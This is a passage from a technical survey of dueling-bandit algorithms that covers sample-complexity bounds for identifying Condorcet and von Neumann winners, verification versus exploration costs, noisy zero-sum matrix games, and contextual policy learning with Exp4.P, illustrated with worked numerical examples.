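H is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a low guess and quadruples it after each failed attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the option that MidSearch returns passes a direct check against all the others. Because the guesses grow fast, most of the duels take place in the last attempt.

Maiti and colleagues tested a version of MidSearch that uses fewer comparisons on matrices designed to be hard for sparring. In these matrices, the winner narrowly beats a runner-up that beats every other option every time, so the runner-up has the better overall record. With 1,024 options and a limit on comparisons of 50 times the classical sum (on the papers' scale of win probability minus one half), MidSearch named the winner in nearly all of 300 trials. The accuracy of sparring with Tsallis-INF fell as the winner's lead over the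 runner-up shrank from 0.2 to 0.025. A variant of Exp3 named the winner in 282 of 300 trials with 32 options, but in only 150 with 128.

### When the classical sum is optimal

If the learner can assume that a Condorcet winner exists, the classical sum is optimal when every other option has its largest losing margin against the winner. Saad and colleagues point out that this condition holds under strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the options can be ranked so that if a ranks above b and b above c, a's margin over c is at least as large as both a's margin over b and b's margin over c. Models that give each option a score and derive the win probabilities from the scores, such as the Bradley-Terry model, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

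A consistent order is not enough by itself. In the example, A beats both other options and C beats B, so the order is A, C, B. But B loses to C by 0.4 and to the top option, A, by only 0.02.

### Ruling out every rival

Once the learner knows that a Condorcet winner exists, it can rule out any option that clearly loses to another. C beats B and A beats C, so neither B nor C is the winner. That leaves A, even though the learner has not compared A with B. The sum of inverse squared margins is now 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5 instead of 2,506. With an error probability of 5% split between the two pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 46 duels for each pair, or 92 in total, compared with about 18,500 for the direct proof.

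But the learner must know which pairs to test. In a simple knockout, two options duel until one is clearly ahead, then the loser drops out and the next option comes in. If B and C meet first, C wins and then loses to A, so the near-tied A and B never duel. With any other opening pair, A must duel B. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier analyse a knockout of this kind in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (2021), and their bound depends on the smallest margin between any two options.

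Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (MAB stands for multi-armed bandit), separates the search for useful pairs from the final proof. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the method for duels, an exploration phase samples all the pairs until it has found a likely winner and, for each rival, the opponent that beats it by the most. This phase only has to be right with some constant probability. A verification phase then duels each rival against its assigned opponent until the loss is certain enough to keep the overall probability of error to δ. If verification fails, the learner starts again.

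Only the verification phase has to meet the strict error limit. Karnin concludes that when δ is very small, identifying the winner is as easy as verifying it. The expected number of duels is of order

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(heaviest loss of b)² + a search cost that doesn't depend on δ.

For A, B and C, the first part is 12.5 log(1/δ). As Saad and colleagues restate the bound, the search part includes the whole classical sum plus a term for examining all the pairs, and comes to about 2,531 in this example, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Karnin's bound therefore still includes the near-tie, but doesn't multiply it by log(1/δ). The first part would exceed the search part only for an error probability below about 10⁻⁸⁸, so search accounts for most of the total at ordinary confidence levels.

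The search also takes many comparisons when there are many options. Even if every margin among a hundred options is 0.4, the term for all the pairs is about 61,000, while the classical sum is about 620.

### Exploration and certification

For each rival, the learner may be able to use a lighter loss that is easier to find than the heaviest one. Saad and colleagues base their analysis on this trade-off. For a rival b, let L(b, s) be the size of its s-th heaviest loss, so that at least s opponents beat b by L(b, s) or more. The number s can be chosen separately for each rival.

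The certification cost is the number of duels needed to confirm the chosen losses once the learner has found them:

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/L(b, s)².

The exploration cost is the price of finding them:

Σ K/(s L(b, s)²) + log(1/δ) × the largest value of K/(s L(b, s)²) for any rival.

An opponent picked at random is one of the s useful ones with probability about s/K, so the learner must try about K/s opponents, and each trial takes about 1/L(b, s)² duels. Certification takes the fewest duels when s = 1, but the search may be long. A larger s shortens the search if the additional losses are nearly as large.

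With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm uses no more duels, up to logarithmic factors, than the classical number or the lowest total for exploration and certification, whichever is smaller. It doesn't need the best values of s as input.

For A, B and C, we can take s = 1 for both rivals. Certification then takes 12.5 log(1/δ) comparisons, and exploration takes 37.5 + 18.75 log(1/δ). The table compares the three bounds at δ = 0.05 for this example and for a larger one. In the larger example, one option beats each of 99 others by 0.02. Each of those 99 beats 49 of the rest by 0.4 and loses to the other 49 by 0.4.

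| Method | A, B and C | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Beat every rival | 7,500 | 740,000 |
| Explore, then verify | 2,600 | 310,000 |
| Exploration plus certification | 130 | 3,200 |

These are only the leading terms of the bounds, so they can't be read as numbers of duels. The last bound omits a factor that grows as the sixth power of a logarithm, which could cancel its whole advantage in a small problem.

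### The elimination algorithm

The algorithm starts with a trial budget T and all K options as candidates. In each round it divides an equal part of the budget among the remaining candidates and gives each a two-part score.

For the strong-opponent part, the algorithm searches all K options, including those it has already dropped, for one that beats the candidate by a lot. It tries many opponents briefly and runs more duels against the promising ones. It then estimates the margin from new duels between the candidate and the opponent it found, counting a positive estimate as zero.

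The weak-opponent part estimates one of the candidate's lower margins against the other remaining candidates, between an eighth and a quarter of the way up from the worst. It is included because the strong-opponent part can leave the winner too close to some rivals. By antisymmetry, at least a quarter of the candidates fail to beat a quarter of the others, which gives many rivals a low value. The winner's value is positive, and a few near-ties don't lower it when the list is long.

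The algorithm adds the two parts, drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the candidates and repeats until one is left. Without noise, A would score 0 + 0.02, and B and C would each score −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. With so few candidates, the weak-opponent part is the lowest margin. If C drops out first, B still scores −0.4 for its loss to C, plus −0.02 for its loss to A. Because the algorithm can keep using C as an opponent, it can drop B without settling the near-tie between A and B.

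The algorithm can stop once either of two checks confirms the surviving candidate. The first check passes if, in every round, even the best of the dropped candidates scored below zero by more than noise could explain. A Condorcet winner's true score is never negative, so none of the dropped candidates can be the Condorcet winner. The second check is the direct proof that the survivor beats every other option. If both checks fail, the algorithm doubles T and starts again.

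Saad and colleagues compared their algorithm with MidSearch and Karnin's method in simulations. With 64 options, they kept the winner's leads fixed and varied the margins among the other options from 0.4 to 0.9. Their algorithm needed fewer duels than MidSearch throughout. Karnin's method improved as those margins grew and was sometimes competitive, but the number of duels it needed rose much faster in a test with 100 to 900 options. The simulations used adjusted constants for all three methods because the theoretical ones are too conservative, so the results support the predicted growth rates more than any particular number of duels.

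### Lower bounds

Before it can name A, the learner has to rule out every matrix in which some rival b is the Condorcet winner. We can build such a matrix by reversing all of b's losses and leaving the other margins alone. The two matrices differ only in the duels between b and the options that beat it, and the most informative of these are against the opponent that beats b by the largest margin. Even if the learner knows which opponent that is, it needs about log(1/δ)/(b's largest losing margin)² duels to rule out b. Each duel can help rule out only the option that is behind in that pair, so we can add these numbers of duels over all rivals to get a lower bound on the total.

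Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier proved a lower bound of this form for the expected number of duels. Saad and colleagues state it with constants, which on the scale of margins gives at least

log(1/(4δ)) × Σ 1/(heaviest loss of b)².

For A, B and C with δ = 0.05, that is only 20 duels. A version of this result also holds for the number of duels that a learner must exceed with probability at least δ. When every rival loses most heavily to the winner, the sum equals the classical one, so the classical number of duels is optimal in that case.

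This argument doesn't account for the search. To show that exploration is also necessary, Saad and colleagues take a matrix without exact ties and rearrange it so that each rival has the same losses as before, but against different opponents. For any learner that is reliable on all matrices with a Condorcet winner, they can find a rearrangement that forces it to make the number of comparisons in the exploration term. A learner might happen to try the most useful pairs of one matrix first, but it can't do so on all the rearranged versions. When a learner doesn't know where the informative losses are, the best total it can guarantee is therefore the sum of the exploration and certification terms, up to logarithmic factors. The same limits hold even if the learner knows that the options have a consistent order.

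### Average cost and high-probability cost

As δ shrinks, Karnin's bound on the expected number of duels approaches 12.5 log(1/δ) for A, B and C, but the high-probability bound of Saad and colleagues approaches 31.25 log(1/δ). The extra 18.75 log(1/δ) comes from searching for a useful opponent. If each attempt succeeds with constant probability, a few attempts are enough on average, but a bound that holds in all but a fraction δ of runs has to allow for about log(1/δ) attempts. Saad and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable and can be as large as a factor of K.

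In a report that NIPS (2016) published with Karnin's paper, a referee had already objected that Karnin compared the expected number of duels with earlier bounds that hold with high probability, which is a stronger guarantee. The referee also warned that the number of duels might vary widely in practice.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier ran Karnin's method 100 times on random matrices of five options with no margin below 0.1. It took 260,000 duels on average, with a standard error of 211,000, which a single run of about 21 million duels could produce. Their own knockout method averaged about 16,000 duels on matrices of the same kind, with a standard error of 1,500. Someone with a fixed budget for human comparisons should therefore look at the number of duels a method needs with high probability, since a low average is little help if the money runs out during an unusually long run.

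### When there may be no Condorcet winner

The proof by elimination fails if the learner can't assume that a Condorcet winner exists. The results of C's duels with A and B are consistent with either a win for A or a cycle, so the learner still has to determine which of A and B beats the other, even though they are nearly tied.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* (2021), study a learner that must either name the Condorcet winner or report that there is none, with a limited probability of error either way. They call this combination of testing and identification "testification". They assume that every margin exceeds some known minimum size, which excludes exact ties. They prove that, whenever a winner exists, the expected number of duels any such learner needs is at least a constant times the classical number. For A, B and C, this lower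 bound is again 2,506 log(1/δ), up to a constant factor.

Maiti and colleagues cite this theorem when they call their algorithm near-optimal for duels. The claim is right for a learner that must allow for cycles, but a learner that can assume a winner exists may need far fewer duels. Their algorithm can't report that there is no winner. If the preferences form a cycle, its final check should keep failing, and it would increase its guess indefinitely.

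Finding one loss for every option proves that no Condorcet winner exists. Noisy Tournament Sampling, the algorithm Haddenhorst and colleagues propose, looks for either kind of proof. It repeats the duel between two options until the results show with enough confidence which is better, then draws an arrow from the better one to the other. An option with arrows to all the others is the Condorcet winner, and if every option has an arrow pointing at it, there is none.

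The algorithm saves duels by choosing which pairs to compare. Without noise, a balanced knockout among K options takes K − 1 comparisons, and its champion has beaten at least log₂ K opponents, rounded down. Only the champion can still be a Condorcet winner, so the only comparisons left are between it and the options it hasn't met. For 100 options, that makes at most 192 of the 4,950 pairs. If a Condorcet winner is known to exist, the 99 knockout comparisons are enough.

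With noise, the algorithm has to repeat each comparison. If every margin is at least m, its expected number of duels is at most of order K log K × log(1/δ)/m². The worst-case lower bound is of order K log(1/δ)/m², so in the worst case, testing whether a winner exists takes about as many duels as finding one that is known to exist. The two tasks differ on matrices like the example, where the winner nearly ties with a rival but its rivals lose heavily to other options.

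Haddenhorst and colleagues also used their test to monitor another algorithm, RUCB, which assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. On a matrix of 13 options without one, RUCB's regret, measured against the Copeland winner, grew in proportion to the number of duels. When the learner switched to a method designed for Copeland winners after the test detected that there was no Condorcet winner, its regret was only a roughly constant amount higher than if it had used that method from the start.

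How much a wrong assumption matters depends on the pair that the learner skipped. If B leads A by 0.02, the 92-duel proof still returns A, which is the wrong answer but a 0.02-approximate winner. If B leads A by 0.4, the same 92 duels still return A, even though B wins 70% of their duels. Another 46 duels between A and B would very probably expose the mistake. If a Condorcet winner might not exist, the learner can therefore check its answer directly against every other option, with enough duels to detect a loss larger than a tolerance ε. This takes on the order of log(K/δ)/ε² duels per option, but it only establishes that the answer is an ε-approximate winner.

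## Exact identification when the winner is a mixture

When the von Neumann winner mixes several options, a learner can face three separate tasks: finding the options in the support, estimating their probabilities, and finding an ε-approximate winner with fewer duels than the worst case requires. Even with only three options, a preference matrix can make one of these tasks require many duels and another require few.

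### Three options in a cycle

Suppose option 1 beats option 2 by x, option 2 beats option 3 by y, and option 3 beats option 1 by z. The winner w has an expected margin of at least zero against each option. Its expected margin against itself is exactly zero, and this is the average of its margins against the single options, weighted by w. So w must tie exactly with every option in its own support. If all three options are in the support, this gives three equations:

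- against option 1: z w(3) − x w(2) = 0
- against option 2: x w(1) − y w(3) = 0
- against option 3: y w(2) − z w(1) = 0

The solution is w(1) : w(2) : w(3) = y : z : x, so each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If x, y and z do not all have the same sign, at least one weight is negative and the solution is not a mixture. If there are also no exact ties, one option beats both others and is the winner by itself.

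The support therefore depends only on the signs of the three margins. Lu and Kijima prove that deciding whether all three options are needed takes on the order of

log(1/δ) / m²

rounds, where m is the smallest of the three margins in absolute value and a round is one duel for each pair. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of each margin and stops once the number of rounds is large compared with the inverse square of the smallest estimate. For the lower bound, they take two matrices that differ only in the sign of the smallest margin and remove the noise from all the other duels. Even then the learner needs at least ln(1/δ)/(2m²) rounds, which is about 3,700 for the cycle among A, B and C, where B leads A by 0.02.

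This lower bound applies to matrices in which the near-tie determines whether there is a cycle. If A and B nearly tie but both beat C by 0.4, there is no cycle whichever is ahead, and about a hundred duels with C are enough to show this. Identifying the winner still requires thousands of duels between A and B.

The weights depend on the margins in a different way. If every estimated margin is within e of the truth and has the right sign, an option's estimated weight is off by at most about

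e (1 + w) / (x + y + z),

where w is its true weight. The sum of the margins matters here, so one near-tie in the cycle does little damage as long as the learner has its direction right. The errors grow when all three margins are small. An ε-approximate winner depends on neither the smallest margin nor the sum, because the winner of any estimated matrix that is accurate to within ε will do.

For each of three cycles, the table uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how many duels per pair are enough for each task with 95% confidence.

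| Margins in the cycle | Support | Weights to within 0.05 | 0.05-approximate winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 60 | 4,700 | 3,800 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.02 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 24,000 | 1.9 million | 3,800 |

The last cycle's weights take the most comparisons to learn but are the least useful, since no option beats any mixture by more than 0.02.

Clear margins do little to reduce the figures in the last column. As in the earlier comparison of two slightly different cycles, both with margins close to 0.4, a learner that reliably finds an ε-approximate winner of whichever cycle it faces needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² duels. An easy matrix can still reduce the number of extra duels needed when there are many options, as in the bound of Ito and colleagues for sparring with Tsallis-INF.

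### Why five options are harder

With five options the winner must still tie with everything in its support, but the weights are no longer single margins. If all five options are in the support, the weight of option 5, before dividing by the total, is

P(1,2) P(3,4) − P(1,3) P(2,4) + P(1,4) P(2,3),

and the other four have the same form, with alternating signs. These expressions are called Pfaffians. By a theorem of Kaplansky that Lu and Kijima use, all the options are needed exactly when these signed expressions are all nonzero and have the same sign. With three options, each Pfaffian is just one margin. With five, it is a sum of products that can nearly cancel even if every margin is large.

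The following matrix belongs to a family that Lu and Kijima constructed to show this. Each cell gives the row option's margin against the column option.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| **2** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| **3** | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **4** | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **5** | 0.78 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

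No pair is close to a tie. The three products for option 2 are 0.16, 0.16 and −0.312, which sum to 0.008, while the total for all five options is 0.648. The winner is (0.247, 0.012, 0.481, 0.012, 0.247), which puts some weight on every option but very little on options 2 and 4.

If option 5's lead over option 1 rises from 0.78 to 0.82, the products for option 2 add up to −0.008 and the winner changes completely, to probability 1/3 each on options 2, 3 and 5. About 46 duels are enough to tell which option is ahead in any one of these pairs. Telling a margin of 0.78 from one of 0.82 takes about 18,400 by Hoeffding's inequality, the same number as for the near-tie between A and B. The normal approximation gives about 3,500, because the scores of a lopsided pair vary less. As with near-ties, finding an approximate winner takes far fewer duels. In the original matrix, the even split among options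 2, 3 and 5 loses to option 1 by less than 0.007.

The equations can also fail to determine the weights. For example, suppose five options are spaced evenly around a circle, and the margin of one over another is half the sine of the angle between them. Each option then beats the next one by 0.48 and the one after that by 0.29. All five Pfaffians are exactly zero, and there are many winners. One gives every option a weight of 1/5, and another gives 0.447 to option 1 and 0.276 each to options 3 and 4.

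If we make options 2 and 5 slightly worse against the other three, this second mixture becomes the only winner. If we do the same to options 1 and 3 instead, the only winner gives 0.447 to option 2 and nothing to option 1. These changes can be as small as we like, so measuring the entries to any fixed accuracy is not enough to estimate the weights for every matrix close to this one. Numerical analysts call such a system of equations ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in its entries can cause large errors in its solution.

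### Testing whether every option is needed

For five or more options, Lu and Kijima measure the difficulty with a number φ. They replace column j of the preference matrix P with a column of ones and call the result Pⱼ. Then φ is the largest entry, in absolute value, of

1ᵀPⱼ⁻¹ − wᵀ

over all columns j, where 1 is a column of ones and w solves the equations for the weights.

An approximate solution is a set of weights, possibly negative, that add up to one and that no option beats by more than ε. These solutions form a region around w whose corners differ from w by at most εφ in any one weight. If φ is large, some approximate solutions are far from w.

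The learner can therefore test whether all the options are needed. Once it has estimated every margin to within ε, the true weights must lie in the region of approximate solutions around the estimated weights. If every weight in that region is positive, all the options are needed. This happens when ε is less than the smallest weight divided by φ, so the number of rounds grows as (φ/smallest weight)².

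The entries of an inverse matrix have its determinant in the denominator, so φ is large when the determinant of some Pⱼ is close to zero. The Pfaffian formulas show when this happens, because

det Pⱼ = w(j) × (sum of the weights before division)².

A determinant can be small because one option's weight nearly vanishes, as in the table of five options, which makes the support hard to determine. It can also be small because all the weights before division are small, as near the circle, and then the weights are hard to determine too.

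Lu and Kijima's algorithm needs a number U that φ is known not to exceed. It also takes a tolerance α, and it may report that a matrix is "α-redundant" if some option's weight is below α. The number of rounds is of order

U² / max(α², smallest weight²) × log(K/δ).

One round again duels every pair once, which means 10 duels for 5 options and 4,851 for 99.

They also prove two lower bounds, using matrices like the one above, where a small change to one margin changes the answer. For any odd number of options from 5 up, the expected number of rounds is at least log(5/(12δ))/(2α²). For each odd number from 5 to 19, it is also at least of order φ² log(1/δ). The second bound stops at 19 because its proof relies on symbolic computer calculations. Both bounds show that some matrices are this hard, but not how hard any other given matrix is.

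For the five-option matrix, φ is about 198. With an error probability of 5%, the algorithm's stopping rule for a positive answer would require about 3.5 billion rounds, or 35 billion duels. A direct calculation gives about 15 million duels. By Hoeffding's inequality, that many are enough to estimate every margin to within about 0.02/7, and at that accuracy none of the five Pfaffians can change sign. The upper bound is much higher because φ already grows as the smallest weight shrinks, and the formula divides by that weight again. At least on this family, the lower bound of order φ² looks closer to the number of duels needed.

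This test is rarely needed when there are many options. With a hundred, for example, some are certain to be unnecessary, and the useful question is which ones. Lu and Kijima leave that question for later work, along with how many comparisons a learner can save by choosing its pairs as it goes.

### Games in which one player has two options

Research on general zero-sum games has gone further on the accuracy of mixed strategies, starting with the smallest games. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) studies how many rounds it takes to reach an approximate equilibrium when one player has n options and the other has two. In each round, the players see each other's choices and a noisy payoff.

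In the two-by-two case, let the payoffs be a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. If the equilibrium is mixed, the row player chooses the first row with probability (d − c)/(a − b − c + d), which makes the column player indifferent between the columns. Two quantities largely determine how many comparisons the learner needs.

The first is Δ, the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or the same column. The signs of these differences determine whether the equilibrium is mixed, so Δ has the same role as the smallest margin in a three-option cycle. The second is D, the size of the denominator a − b − c + d. When D is small, a small error in the payoffs moves the equilibrium a long way.

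How D enters the bound depends on what counts as a good answer. As Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, restate the results, finding a pair of strategies whose payoff is within ε of the game's value takes on the order of

min{ 1/ε², max{ 1/Δ², 1/(εD) } }

samples, ignoring logarithms. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε has a simple explanation. Payoff estimates with an error of e put each player's probability off by about e/D. Near a mixed equilibrium, a deviation by one player alone doesn't change the payoff, so only the product of the two deviations counts. The payoff is therefore off by about D × (e/D)² = e²/D. Setting this equal to ε gives e² = εD, and an accuracy of e takes about 1/e² samples.

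But a strategy should usually do well against any opponent, including one who exploits its errors. Under this stricter standard, 1/(εD) becomes c/(ε²D²), where c is another constant of the game, and Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. The number of comparisons is therefore again of order 1/ε², though the constant can be smaller in favourable games.

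When the row player has more than two options, Lu and Kijima's algorithm first looks for the two rows that the equilibrium uses and then treats the game as two-by-two. They note that the number of samples needed then also depends on the difference between the game's value and the payoff from playing a suboptimal row. A row that does almost as well as the equilibrium takes many samples to exclude.

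Little of this carries over directly to preference matrices. With two options, the preference matrix has zeros on the diagonal and margins m and −m off it, so D = 0 − m + m + 0 = 0, and the mixed case arises only when the options are exactly tied. A cycle needs at least three options for each player, so it cannot occur in a game with two columns.

In duels, a learner can meet the looser standard by playing any option against itself, so the standard is trivial for the same reason Nash regret is. An ε-approximate von Neumann winner corresponds to the stricter standard, for which the number of samples still grows as 1/ε².

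### Solving the estimated game repeatedly

Jiang's *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization with Noisy Feedback* proposes a linear programming method for games of any size, and Jiang and Zhang develop the method at length. Its main bound grows as 1/ε times constants that depend on the game.

The first stage looks for the support. It samples every pair equally often, solves the estimated game and goes through the options one by one, dropping any whose removal leaves the game's value unchanged. The remaining options support an equilibrium of the estimated game. A similar pass selects the opponent's options against which this equilibrium must tie. If the true game has several equilibria, the method settles on one of them. SPAR2 also eliminates options, but its guarantee requires a unique winner.

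The second stage estimates the weights. In each round it samples one random pair from the selected options, updates its estimates and solves the linear equations for the weights again. It also tracks the cumulative amount by which its past mixtures have missed the required ties, and spreads the correction over the remaining rounds. It outputs the average of all these mixtures.

Three constants appear in the bound:

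- The gap γ (which Jiang and Zhang call δ) is the smallest positive loss in the value of the game when a player has to give up some set of options. The opponent's options count too, in games where the first player keeps only options that are enough for an equilibrium. In the cycle where B leads A by 0.02, giving up either B or C costs about 0.0098, and this is γ. In the five-option matrix above, γ is below 0.007 although no pair is close to a tie.
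- The constant σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix in the equations for the weights. Its inverse is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify an error. For the cycle among A, B and C, σ is about 0.47, so the near-tie hardly affects it. If all three margins were 0.02, it would be about 0.035.
- The constant σ₀ is the lowest such value, adjusted for size, over all the candidate supports whose equations are solvable. A badly conditioned group of options can therefore raise the bound even if the winner uses none of them.

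For K options and a support of size s, the number of duels is of order

K² (1/γ² + 1/σ₀²) log(K/ε) + (s^7.5/σ³) × log(K/ε)/ε.

The first term comes from finding the support and the second from finding the weights. The tolerance ε appears in the first term only through a logarithm, so the detailed bound is better than the headline version, which multiplies K² by 1/ε. The constants don't have to be known in advance because the method can estimate them as it runs, but estimating γ requires solving a mixed integer program, a harder kind of optimisation problem.

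However, the method guarantees less than an ε-approximate winner. It bounds the bias, which is the distance between an equilibrium and the *average* output over many independent runs, so the output of any single run can still be far from an equilibrium. Similarly, if the true margin is 0.02, the score of a single duel, +1 or −1, is an unbiased estimate of it but is always off by at least 0.98.

After N rounds, the bias is of order 1/N, but the output of one run can easily be off by about 1/√N. When N is of order 1/ε, that error is about √ε, far more than ε. Averaging about 1/ε runs would reduce it to ε, but would take order 1/ε² rounds in total. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that a high-probability guarantee requires several runs, and they use the difference between such a guarantee and a bound on the bias to explain why their result doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound for two-by-two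 games. The cycle with margins of 0.4 leads to the same conclusion for duels, where a learner that needs a reliable answer from one run can't avoid order 1/ε² comparisons.

The constants are also too large for the bound to be a practical guide. The algorithm sets the length of its second stage to 4,120 × s^7.5/σ³ × log(K²/ε)/ε. For A, B and C with ε = 0.02, this is about 47 billion duels. Estimating all three margins to within 0.02 takes only 72,000 duels and gives a 0.02-approximate winner with 95% probability.

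The first term becomes useless when γ is tiny, so Jiang and Zhang add a second bound that does not contain γ. This bound grows as 1/ε² and still depends on σ₀. They remark that if 1/ε² growth is acceptable, a learner could simply estimate the game and solve it once.

These upper bounds hold for every payoff matrix, so unlike the results for two columns, they apply unchanged to preference matrices. Jiang and Zhang name dueling bandits as their first application. The method doesn't use antisymmetry. A learner that did could fill in two entries with each duel, skip the diagonal and take the value of the game as known, which would reduce the number of duels by a constant factor. The bounds don't show whether antisymmetry allows a larger saving.

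### The open problem

In *Open Problem*, Maiti (2025) asks how the minimum number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game depends on the particular game. An answer would include a formula for this number in terms of the matrix entries, an algorithm that attains it, and a proof that no reliable algorithm can use fewer samples. Such formulas are common for ordinary bandits, but Maiti notes that noisy matrix games have received much less attention.

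Jiang and Zhang's work appeared after the question was posed but does not settle it. Their 1/ε bound is an upper bound on the number of comparisons a small bias requires, and their constants probably reflect the method of proof as much as the difficulty of the game. For example, it is hard to see why a badly conditioned set of options that are not part of the winner should make the winner harder to find.

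An algorithm for general zero-sum games would also work for preference learning, since every preference matrix is a zero-sum game, but the matching lower bound might not carry over. Proofs that a game is hard usually compare it with slightly different games that have other equilibria, and for duels those games would also have to be antisymmetric. This restriction leaves fewer alternatives to rule out, so preference learning might need fewer duels than the general formula requires.

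## Winners over policies when the best choice depends on context

So far, the margin between any two options has been the same in every duel. But in web search, the better ranking may depend on the query or the person who typed it. The context is the information a learner sees before choosing, and a policy is a rule that picks an option for each context. In the setting of Dudík and colleagues, a context x and a preference matrix P are drawn each round from an unknown joint distribution. The learner sees x but not P, chooses two options and observes the outcome of their duel.

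### Policies as options

Dudík and colleagues start from a finite list of N policies, such as a set of decision trees, and treat each policy as an option. The margin of policy π over policy ρ is the margin between the options they pick, averaged over contexts:

M(π, ρ) = E[P(π(x), ρ(x))].

The resulting N × N matrix is antisymmetric because every P is, so it has a von Neumann winner by the same minimax argument as before. This winner is a probability distribution over policies that no policy on the list beats on average.

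It can differ from the winner we would get by treating each context separately. Suppose half of a search engine's users are novices and half are experts, and the options are three rankings with these margins:

| | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| **B over C** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **C over A** | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A is the Condorcet winner for novices and B for experts. But if the list contains only the three policies that each show everyone the same ranking, their average margins form a cycle, so the von Neumann winner gives each policy probability 1/3. That includes the policy that shows C, which is the best ranking for neither group.

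We can add a fourth policy that shows A to novices and B to experts. It beats "always A" by 0.1, "always B" by 0.3 and "always C" by 0.2, so it is the Condorcet winner among the four. It also beats the old mixture by 0.2, or 60 to 40.

If the list contains every possible policy, the policy-level winner is also a von Neumann winner in each context that can occur. This is because a mixture that lost to some option in one context would also lose to a policy that picked that option there and at least tied elsewhere. But with three options and a thousand contexts, the full list has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A shorter list makes learning easier but may leave out good policies.

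The methods for a plain list of options would also work here, but sparring over N options takes on the order of N/ε² duels, which is far too many for lists this long. These methods don't use the fact that a duel between A and B in some context gives information about every pair of policies that would have picked A and B there. A learner that uses it can replace N with ln N, which is only about 1,100 for the list of 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

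### Sparring with Exp4.P

Beygelzimer and co-authors published Exp4.P, a bandit learner for policies, in 2011. It keeps a weight for each policy on the list. When a context arrives, it adds up the weights of the policies that recommend each option and plays options roughly in proportion to these totals. It then uses Exp3's method to calculate the credit for the option it played, and gives that credit to every policy that recommended the option.

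With probability at least 1 − δ, the total reward of Exp4.P falls short of the best policy's by at most 12 √(KT ln(N/δ)). Dudík and colleagues let two copies spar and prove regret of order

√(KT ln(N/δ)).

The regret now compares the learner with the best policy on the list. Part of the ln N comes from the guarantee for each copy, and the rest comes from bounding the accumulated noise in the duel outcomes for all N policies at once. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and matrices.

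When the rounds are independent random draws, averaging one copy's weights over the rounds gives an ε-approximate winner, as with basic sparring. This takes on the order of K ln(N/δ)/ε² duels.

With δ = 0.05, increasing the number of policies from a million to a trillion raises ln(N/δ) from 16.8 to 30.6, so the number of duels less than doubles. But Exp4.P stores and updates a weight for every policy, so its memory and its running time per round grow a millionfold. If describing a policy takes 100 bits, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Then ln N is only about 69, but no computer could store the weights.

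### Uniform exploration

Dudík and colleagues also analyse a simpler way to collect data. In each of m rounds, the learner draws an ordered pair (a, b) uniformly from the K² pairs and observes the outcome r, which is +1 or −1. It then builds a matrix P̂ with K²r in cell (a, b) and zeros elsewhere. For example, if there are three options and A beats B, cell (A, B) contains 9.

Any single P̂ is a terrible estimate, but it is unbiased. The learner draws each pair with probability 1/K², so the expected value of a cell is (1/K²) × K² × P(a, b) = P(a, b). The estimated margin between two policies is the average over the rounds of the cell they would have picked:

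M̂(π, ρ) = (1/m) Σᵢ P̂ᵢ(π(xᵢ), ρ(xᵢ)).

A cell can be as large as K² in absolute value, but it is usually zero, so its variance is at most K⁴ × 1/K² = K². Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values and would lead to a bound that grows as K⁴. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. It limits the probability that M̂(π, ρ) is too high by more than a small error e, and likewise the probability that it is too low by more than e, to about

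exp(−me²/(2K²)).

There are N² ordered pairs of policies, and each estimate can be too high or too low, which makes 2N² possible errors. If each of these has a probability of at most δ/(2N²), then all the estimates are accurate together with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting the expression equal to δ/(2N²) gives

m = 2K² ln(2N²/δ)/e².

The number of pairs appears only inside a logarithm, and squaring N doubles ln N, so m is of order K² ln(N/δ)/e². Because M̂ may not be antisymmetric, a tolerance of ε requires e = ε/2.

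Ignoring constant factors, uniform exploration needs K times as many duels as sparring with Exp4.P, where K is the number of options. But the constants in the proofs also affect the comparison. For ten options, a million policies, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the leading terms of both bounds are about 2.5 million duels. For a hundred options, they are about 25 million for sparring and 250 million for uniform exploration.

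### Solving a game too large to write down

The duels are now affordable, but M̂ still has N² cells. Dudík and colleagues avoid writing it out by describing each policy only by what it does in the m contexts that the learner has seen. The vector v(π) has one entry for each combination of a round and an option. The entry is 1/√m if π picks that option in that round's context, and zero otherwise. If B is the matrix with P̂₁, ..., P̂ₘ as blocks along its diagonal, then

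v(π)ᵀ B v(ρ) = M̂(π, ρ).

B has only mK rows and columns, however long the list is. In this compact game, each player chooses a weighted average of policy vectors, which corresponds to a mixture of policies. There are still too many policies to try one by one, so the learner needs a way to search them.

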